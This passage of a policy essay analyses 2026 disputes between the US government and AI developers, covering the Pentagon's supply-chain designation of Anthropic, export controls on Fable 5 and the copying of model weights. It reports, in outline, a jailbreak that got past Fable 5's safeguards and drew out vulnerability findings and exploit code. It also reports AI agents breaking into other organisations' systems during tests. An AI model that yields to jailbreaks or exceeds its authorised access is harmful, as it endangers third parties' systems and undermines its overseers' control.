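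An order to supply the same model without the two prohibitions would have been harder to defend. The act also lets the president make a company accept contracts, and lets him allocate materials and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Government lawyers could argue that the order would change only the contract, not the model. Anthropic could answer that it sold Claude to everyone with these limits, so Claude without them was a product it did not offer. The regulations normally let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. But Anthropic had already given the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers, which weakened its argument. Rozenshtein thought the act's broad wording slightly favoured the government, but the government has made little use of the power to allocate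 goods since the Korean War, and courts have barely tested it.

The case for making Anthropic retrain Claude is the weakest. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the regulations let companies reject orders for things they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to make companies produce new things. The government could reply that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, but that case rested on an old procedural statute that gave the government much less power. Anthropic could also claim that forced retraining would make it express values it rejects, but whether a model is speech remains unsettled.

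It is unclear which of these orders would have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The California court treated the two prohibitions as purely contractual, in which case new contract terms would have been enough. The appeals court in Washington stressed that Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeals court's record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments and classified documents. If refusals of that kind were the obstacle, the Pentagon would have needed Claude to be retrained.

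The decision not to use the act also changed the threat Anthropic faced. Disobeying an order under the act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. The Pentagon would have had Claude on its own terms for at least those days. Designating the company a supply-chain risk could hurt Anthropic, but it could not give the military access to Claude without restrictions.

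### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 (the defence purchasing law) and 41 U.S.C. 4713 (part of the 2018 supply-chain law). Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the first designation on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 requires a risk from an "adversary", and Lin held that it covers covert acts and does not apply to a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained why milder measures would not be enough, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin found that the government had violated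 the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin's ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

The government won the other case. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against court interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers anyone who might deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, not only adversaries, and the majority read "manipulate"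 to include controlling how a product works. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but that its motives were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had interpreted "manipulate" too broadly.

The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions, and the rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two statutes. They are harder to reconcile on retaliation. Lin found that the government had set out to make an example of a critic, while the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms.

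As a result, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the wider federal ban and the boycott are blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, is that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request when Morse wrote.

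### Why Anthropic did not give way

Hegseth's ultimatum was compellence in Schelling's sense, because he demanded that Anthropic do something new by a deadline. It became public within days, which made it embarrassing for either side to retreat. Anthropic had given up its other restrictions in the negotiations, but it made no concession on the two prohibitions in response to the ultimatum.

Legal doubt explains part of the refusal. Suppose a company expects a ban to cost it $3bn but thinks there is an 80% chance that a court will block the ban before it does much damage. Its expected loss is then about $600m, which makes defiance look much cheaper. Anthropic won an injunction against most of the measures within a month, but it was still taking a large risk. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and one of the two designations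 has survived. Rozenshtein thought the government had a slightly better argument on the demand for new contract terms, and he pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone was frightening enough.

The two threats also undermined each other. The military had little reason to compel Anthropic to supply Claude unless Claude was hard to replace, in which case banning it would hurt the military too. At the February meeting, Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, which made the ban more believable and the compulsion less so. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban. The six-month phase-out also suggests that officials knew an immediate break would be disruptive.

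The government could reasonably argue that Claude was both essential and a risk, because an army has most to fear from an unreliable supplier when it cannot do without the product. But that is a reason to find a replacement before confronting the supplier. It also does not explain why Michael, who had told Hegseth that Anthropic was a hostile company and an unacceptable threat, was still trying to agree a contract the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

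Anthropic probably refused mainly because its commitments mattered to it. It told the court that giving up the two limits would defeat the purpose for which it was founded. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so he had already accepted losing the contract. Only the wider measures, which threatened Anthropic's business with other agencies and with defence contractors, could add much pressure. Because Anthropic was known for its safety work, it may also have worried about losing staff and customers if it gave in. Outsiders cannot tell how its directors weighed these things, but money alone does not easily explain why the company would risk billions over two clauses in a contract worth at most $200m.

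The government gave Anthropic little assurance that complying would end the dispute. It later argued in Lin's court that the company might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have protected Anthropic. The argument came too late to influence Amodei's decision, but it gives other developers facing such an ultimatum reason to doubt that compliance would protect them.

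By the time Hegseth met Amodei, several other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted them for classified work too. The ultimatum cannot have caused these agreements, because it came after them. OpenAI announced a classified contract the day after the ban and claimed limits much like Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that the published wording might do little more than repeat existing law and policy, which the government can change.

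It is too early to say how much refusing has cost Anthropic. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports the company's claim that it has lost billions of dollars in business because it was excluded from military contracts. It also reports that Anthropic raised $81.3bn when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest such sale to date. Investors evidently did not expect the surviving designation to ruin the company, though they might have been more cautious if Lin had not blocked the rest.

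### Who should set the limits on military use?

The government objected to a private company having a say in how the military uses Claude, and its case does not depend on wanting to do either of the things that Anthropic prohibited. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not Amodei. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company for permission if it needed an exception during an operation, which would be a serious problem for a commander with minutes to act. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued similarly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump,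 that Anthropic may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses.

Michael was still making the case in November. He complained in a CNBC interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. Those prohibitions are much wider than the two in the court record.

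Critics reply that a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon had agreed to these limits, and Anthropic said they had never affected a mission. Amodei's concern about weapons was partly technical. Anthropic was well placed to judge when Claude might fail because it had trained and tested the model, and a lawful use can still be unsafe. Lawful surveillance can be unsafe too if, as Amodei argued, the law has not caught up with what AI can do. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among the former officials who urged the full appeals court to rehear the case.

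The government has the stronger argument about who should have the final say over military operations. A rule that let suppliers overrule commanders would be hard to defend, even if the supplier's judgement was good in this case. But this is an argument for choosing another supplier, or for asking Congress to set rules for military AI, as Rozenshtein recommended. It is a much weaker argument for a boycott that could have deprived Anthropic of the computing power it needed to serve anyone.

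### When the threat is against the safeguards

Anthropic wanted to withhold Claude from a use it considered unsafe, and the Pentagon threatened it for doing so. Officials could use a power to compel access to demand less caution as well as more. If the Pentagon had obtained and enforced an order for Claude without limits, Anthropic would have had to supply the model for uses its own experts thought it could not handle.

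This weakens assurance. If Tarn, the hypothetical developer, expects that the government could ban it for refusing to remove its repaired safeguards for a government customer, it has less reason to repair them before release. Tarn might also become less open with officials. In Lin's court, 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from publicly discussing AI's risks. Officials who hear less from such people are less likely to learn of a dangerous model before its release.

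A threat against an unsafe release could work even though this one failed to move Anthropic. Hegseth asked the company to abandon limits it regarded as part of its purpose. A demand to delay a model until its safeguards worked would appeal to the same commitments, and Anthropic might accept it with little pressure. A developer that cared mainly about being first to market could do the opposite, readily dropping its restrictions for the Pentagon but resisting a delay. The government would also need less from the developer, since suspending a hosted model requires no retraining or new contract. The administration tried a restriction of that kind in June, when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5.

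## Did the June 2026 order against Fable 5 deter other developers?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic shut both down worldwide within hours, and the department lifted its restrictions on 30 June. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model, so other developers learned that officials were willing to do so. It is harder to tell whether this made them more careful, because a series of accidents later that summer gave them other reasons for caution.

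### From a voluntary framework to a worldwide shutdown

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on frontier models, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, gives agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

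The order adds that nothing in these provisions authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the restrictions on Fable 5 a "stark contradiction" of that promise. The restrictions did go against its spirit, but there was less of a legal conflict, because the order leaves departments' powers under other laws intact and Commerce relied on one of those powers.

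Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June, before the framework existed. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems.

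Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the result in general terms: the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

The government heard of the report and contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

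Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, although Lutnick had not ordered a complete shutdown.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew all the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach foreign militaries.

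By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and deal with them.

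### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. It usually changes those rules through a public process, but it can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for particular exports. The government does not publish these letters. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) notes that BIS has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Under the same rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so export rules could apply inside Anthropic's own offices.

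The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the two grounds Lutnick gave. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

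Lawyers doubted that either ground covered the use of a hosted model, since the weights never leave the developer's computers. BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and they are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

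Lutnick also did not say what the controlled item was. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter named no such item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests the government might argue that answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack could themselves count as technology. That argument would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them, which was the point in dispute.

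The order's breadth was also a problem. The regulation on military intelligence is tied to specific countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter. He said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same review as licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That may be correct for ordinary letters, but the emerging-technology section may have stricter requirements of its own.

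The order looked vulnerable in court, at least as it applied to ordinary users, though Rozenshtein thought it more plausible than the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sued over that label within days of the formal notices, but it negotiated over the order. It faced criminal penalties if it kept serving foreigners, and agreement was easier because officials wanted it to strengthen a safeguard rather than remove one. After negotiations, Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks. A threat with a doubtful legal basis can evidently work for as long as a developer would need to get a judge to block it, and the first few weeks after a launch matter a great deal to a company with competitors.

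### Was the release reckless?

Officials blamed Anthropic for the order. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the controls as a last resort. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official called the company's response reckless. Several people told the outlet that the government had made clear beforehand that this release would be the first test of the executive order.

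Anthropic's side disputes almost every part of this account. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Someone close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and had approved its release. No formal approval existed under the June framework, so any approval must have been informal.

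The two sides also disagree about what the jailbreak unlocked. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities. When it repeated the reported tasks on other models, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and weaker Anthropic model, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

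These are a company's tests of its own product, and the company had much to gain from the result. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Kessler said the department assesses such risks at CAISI, and he denied that the letter had been based on a phone call. These statements do not directly conflict, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap worth closing. But they make it harder to see why the gap required a worldwide ban that same evening.

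The account of the phone calls is much harder to check because it rests mostly on anonymous sources, but it matters more for deterrence. If Anthropic refused a reasonable request to repair a serious flaw, other developers can avoid the same treatment by answering such requests promptly. But if officials gave the company 90 minutes and no details, even a careful developer could be treated the same way.

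On the evening of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would therefore halt new releases across the industry. This is a good objection to a rule that punishes developers whenever a jailbreak exists, because they could not avoid punishment by taking more care. It is weaker against the rule Sacks described, under which a developer loses its model for refusing to fix a known weakness.

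The two sides had no agreed measure of how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic later proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, this jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. The scale might reduce such disputes, but officials have not said they will be bound by it.

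### What users lost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use the company's older models, but businesses that had built their work around Fable 5 had no warning. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government, claiming that cutting off its Canadian teams had significantly affected its business (HSF Kramer, 2026). It asked the court to strike down the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Lutnick withdrew the letter within days of the lawsuit, which left the court with much less reason to decide whether it had.

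The ban also hurt people who were trying to prevent attacks. Allied governments were already using Mythos to search for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and politicians in Britain and France took the episode as a warning against relying on American technology. The order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from Fable 5, the model whose safeguards the government wanted repaired. The letter of 26 June let them use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

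Costs like these make up C in the government's comparison, and they were high enough that both sides wanted a quick settlement. They may be lower next time, because a company that can tell foreigners from Americans could obey a similar order without a worldwide shutdown. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. But the threat would be weaker if the company stood to lose only its foreign users. Americans could also keep using a model that officials considered unsafe.

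### OpenAI's limited launch

The next developer with a major release was OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It gave access to a small group of partners instead of the general public. OpenAI said publicly that the government had requested the limited launch and that it had told officials who the partners were. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government was approving access customer by customer. The administration cleared a broad launch around 8 July.

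The Center for American Progress presents this as proof that the order was working as intended. The order probably did make refusal look more dangerous. A week earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) had reported that developers and their customers were worried about the government's willingness to intervene.

However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch bad news and said that the company had been planning open access. OpenAI still had that plan two weeks after Anthropic lost both its newest models, and changed it when officials asked. This is evidence of compliance with a request rather than deterrence, which would mean that a developer held back without being asked.

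This does not show that deterrence failed. A threat against unsafe releases should not affect a developer with good reason to think its model is safe, and OpenAI may have thought so. The executive order could also explain what OpenAI did, since it invited developers to do almost exactly that. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on that framework. It might have agreed to a brief delay even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic.

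A small concession is also poor evidence of how strong a threat is. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $50m, and an order like the one against Fable 5 would cost it $500m. Accepting the delay makes sense if refusing would raise the chance of an order by more than ten percentage points. Now suppose that releasing a model before its safeguards work would earn the developer $400m, as it would the hypothetical developer Tarn. The expected cost of an order exceeds that gain only if the chance of an order is above 80%. The same developer could therefore accept the short delay and still release the unsafe model.

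### Restraint without a request

Some later releases look more like deterrence because no government request has been reported. Anthropic's own next release is poor evidence of deterrence, however. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Anthropic had already divided its models the same way on 9 June, three days before the order.

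OpenAI's decision on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better candidate, because a successful deterrent would lead other developers to give up planned releases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. But the researchers worried about what the model might do on its own, whereas Lutnick had acted because foreign intelligence services might misuse a model whose safeguards had a gap.

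Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The best-known case was the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that had just been through such an incident would have wanted to avoid another, whatever it thought of export controls. It also had to consider lawsuits, customers' trust and objections from staff. The European Commission could also enforce the AI Act from 2 August.

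The order's effect should be easiest to see before these disclosures began. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, so for between five and six weeks developers knew about the order but the public did not know about the incidents. The clearest change to a release in that period was to GPT-5.6, and the government had requested it. Six weeks is short, and a developer that improved its safeguards might not have announced it. Still, the timing suggests that the autumn's restraint is more likely to have come from the incidents than from the order.

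Ellison and Wolfram's study of drug prices suggests a better test. If the order deterred other developers, those with many foreign customers and models that are good at hacking should have become more cautious than the rest. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and each releases a few major models a year, so even a careful comparison might not answer the question.

Anthropic's restraint was the most costly. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would start training its next model in January, at least six weeks late, and had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company would use the time to move staff to safety work and better protect its model weights from theft. Amodei said the delay was a precaution, not a response to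 a particular danger. He also wanted Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

Fear of another export order probably does not explain this. Lutnick's letter restricted access to finished models, so starting to train a new one a few weeks earlier would not have broken such a rule. Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases two days before the order against Fable 5, and his company had argued for caution for years. The summer's events may have strengthened that view, but outsiders cannot separate their effect from that of everything else that happened to Anthropic in 2026.

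### The lesson officials drew, and the one developers may have drawn

Kessler came closest to describing the order as a deterrent. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

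This is a threat to punish developers for staying out of the framework. A developer could join, give officials 30 days with its model and still release it with poor safeguards, or stay out and release a very safe one. The threat improves safety only if officials use their early access to find real flaws and insist on repairs. This access would raise p, the chance that somebody finds the danger before release, which may be the order's most useful effect.

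A developer might also notice that Anthropic had done much of what Kessler was asking for. By its own account, it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government, and it still lost the model. Other developers may have raised their estimate of the deterrence condition's r, the chance of intervention against a company that has complied. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon gave them another reason to do so, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls as proof that he had been right about the company. A rival could decide that its best protection was to stay on good terms with the administration, which has little to do with making models safer.

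The government did not make its expectations much clearer afterwards. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework can still influence developers that took part in the talks, since they may know what officials want, but it gives no guidance to other companies or to customers trying to judge whether a model might become unavailable. The Center for American Progress concluded that the framework had become a licensing system in all but name. That fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public, although a real deployment licence would have had published conditions, and developers would have been legally required to apply for it.

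### Since the September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the main ones as internal controls on models during training and use, a team to check that the controls work, outside audits, and oversight by company boards. Trump called this self-policing and "morally binding". Companies may have signed partly to forestall stricter rules, as drug companies did when they promised to restrain their prices in 1993. But the administration was now asking for much less than it had imposed in June, so a developer could reasonably have lowered its estimate of q, the chance that the government acts.

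Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Force told developers they should report incidents and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Clayton said that people wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that the Force was considering making incident reports compulsory.

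In his example, officials treated Anthropic more gently than they had in June. During tests between May and August, the company's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat. No export-control order is known to have followed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face either, although it did far more obvious harm than the Fable 5 jailbreak. One defence of this difference is that export law concerns foreign access to technology and is poorly suited to accidents in a company's own tests. Even so, a developer comparing these cases would struggle to predict which dangers would lead to an order.

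Commerce is not known to have restricted another model between October and early December. Its letters are private, so an unreported restriction is possible, but the sudden disappearance of a popular model would be hard to hide. The department did extend its controls on computing power. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a rule published in November requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies remote use of more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence.

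It applies to chips and servers, however, and does not cover remote access to a model. It also formally cancelled the Biden administration's rule on model weights, which BIS had already stopped enforcing. There is still no published standard for when Commerce would restrict a model, so developers have to infer one from the June letter and officials' later comments on it.

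## How does the copying of model weights weaken the threat?

A government that seizes a frontier model may not control every copy of it, because model weights are files and files are easy to copy. When American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, there was no second copy of the bank to keep operating. A government that seizes a steel mill likewise decides whether the mill makes steel. But a model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) counts this unlimited replication among the reasons AI needs new forms of governance.

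An order to suspend the model of Tarn, the hypothetical developer with weak safeguards, would bind Tarn but not anyone who had already downloaded the model's files. Unlike the inspectors who recalled the medicine in 1937, officials could not tell when they had found every copy.

### The harm that an order can still prevent

Copying the weights lowers s, the share of the harm that an order can still prevent, which makes the government's condition for acting, s × H > C, harder to meet. With expected harm (H) of $5bn and a cost (C) of $2bn, suspending Tarn's model was worthwhile as long as Tarn held the only copy. Suppose other people already have the weights, so that an order would prevent only 30% of the harm. Suspension would then prevent $1.5bn of harm at a cost of $2bn, and the government would do better to leave the model alone. Tarn's board can do the same calculation before the release,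 so it has little reason to fear a suspension.

The break-even point in this example is 40%. It is lower for a cheaper measure, so a restriction that costs the government $200m is worthwhile if it prevents more than 4% of the harm. But a mild restriction also costs Tarn much less than a suspension would, so copying most weakens the threat of the large sanctions that deter best.

Even without copying, s can be low from the start if rival models can do the same damage. Anthropic made roughly this argument about Fable 5.

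### Open release

A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently gives up the control it would have over a hosted model. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. When AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards barely interfered.

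Such models can already do serious harm. GLM-5.3, a later model from the same company, Z.ai, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to an October 2026 report summarised on *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI. If Z.ai regretted releasing GLM-5.3, it could shut down its own service, but Firefox's developers would still have to assume that attackers had the model.

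An order can still help after an open release. Officials could tell the large websites that distribute the files to remove them and tell cloud companies to stop offering the model, and most businesses would obey. That might prevent most of the harm from a model that gave ordinary users bad advice. But Tarn's model is dangerous because it helps people attack power stations, and those people are the least likely to delete their copies.

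Open release also reduces what Tarn stands to lose. Once other companies can offer the same model, a suspension of Tarn's service might cost it $300m instead of $1.5bn. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is only $150m, even if the government is certain to act.

A government could avoid these problems by controlling the release of weights, but the current American administration seems reluctant to do so. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open AI development in July, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the administration's voluntary framework for frontier models reportedly leaves out open models. There are reasonable grounds for this reluctance. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Ball thought in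 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but warned that later models could change this.

### Theft

A thief who takes Tarn's weights probably will not publish them, so fewer people gain the model than after an open release. But they may be the people the government least wants to have it, and Tarn and the government may not know they have it. If a foreign intelligence agency has a copy, suspending Tarn's service does as much harm as it would have before the theft but achieves far less, because it cuts off the power companies that pay for the service without stopping the agency from using the model.

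In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) treat the theft of weights by a foreign actor as one of three emergencies for which the US government should prepare. They warn that a leak or theft could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond to an AI threat, and conclude that protections must be in place before developers build sufficiently capable systems. *Certified Safe* similarly recommends regulating from early in development. A step-in right that begins at public release is too late, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends.

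The public can't easily judge how often weights are stolen, because a developer has little reason to announce a theft. In January 2026, however, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing related trade secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies. His files concerned the computers on which Google trains its models, not the weights, but the case shows that an employee can be as much of a risk as an outsider. Anthropic evidently takes the danger seriously, since it gave better protection of its weights as one purpose of the delay it announced in November.

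### Copies that the developer hands over

Developers also deliberately give weights to other organisations. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude, Anthropic could not see how the department used it or shut it down. Anthropic also sells Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, so the model runs on machines that Anthropic does not own.

These copies are less of a problem than stolen ones, because the government knows who holds them. It can address an order to both Tarn and its cloud partner, and Tarn's contract can require the partner to stop when Tarn does. But a recipient can let a copy leak. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly within about a week. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

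A copy abroad is harder for the American government to control. If a foreign subsidiary of Tarn runs the copy, an American order can require Tarn to tell the subsidiary to stop. But the subsidiary's government might forbid it to comply, particularly if local hospitals or ministries rely on the model. If the copy belongs to an independent foreign partner, Tarn can rely only on its contract with that partner. The Biden administration's cancelled rule on model weights would have required American developers to get a licence before exporting the weights of their most powerful closed models. Without that rule, officials have lost a regular opportunity to ask where copies are going.

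### Copying the abilities without the file

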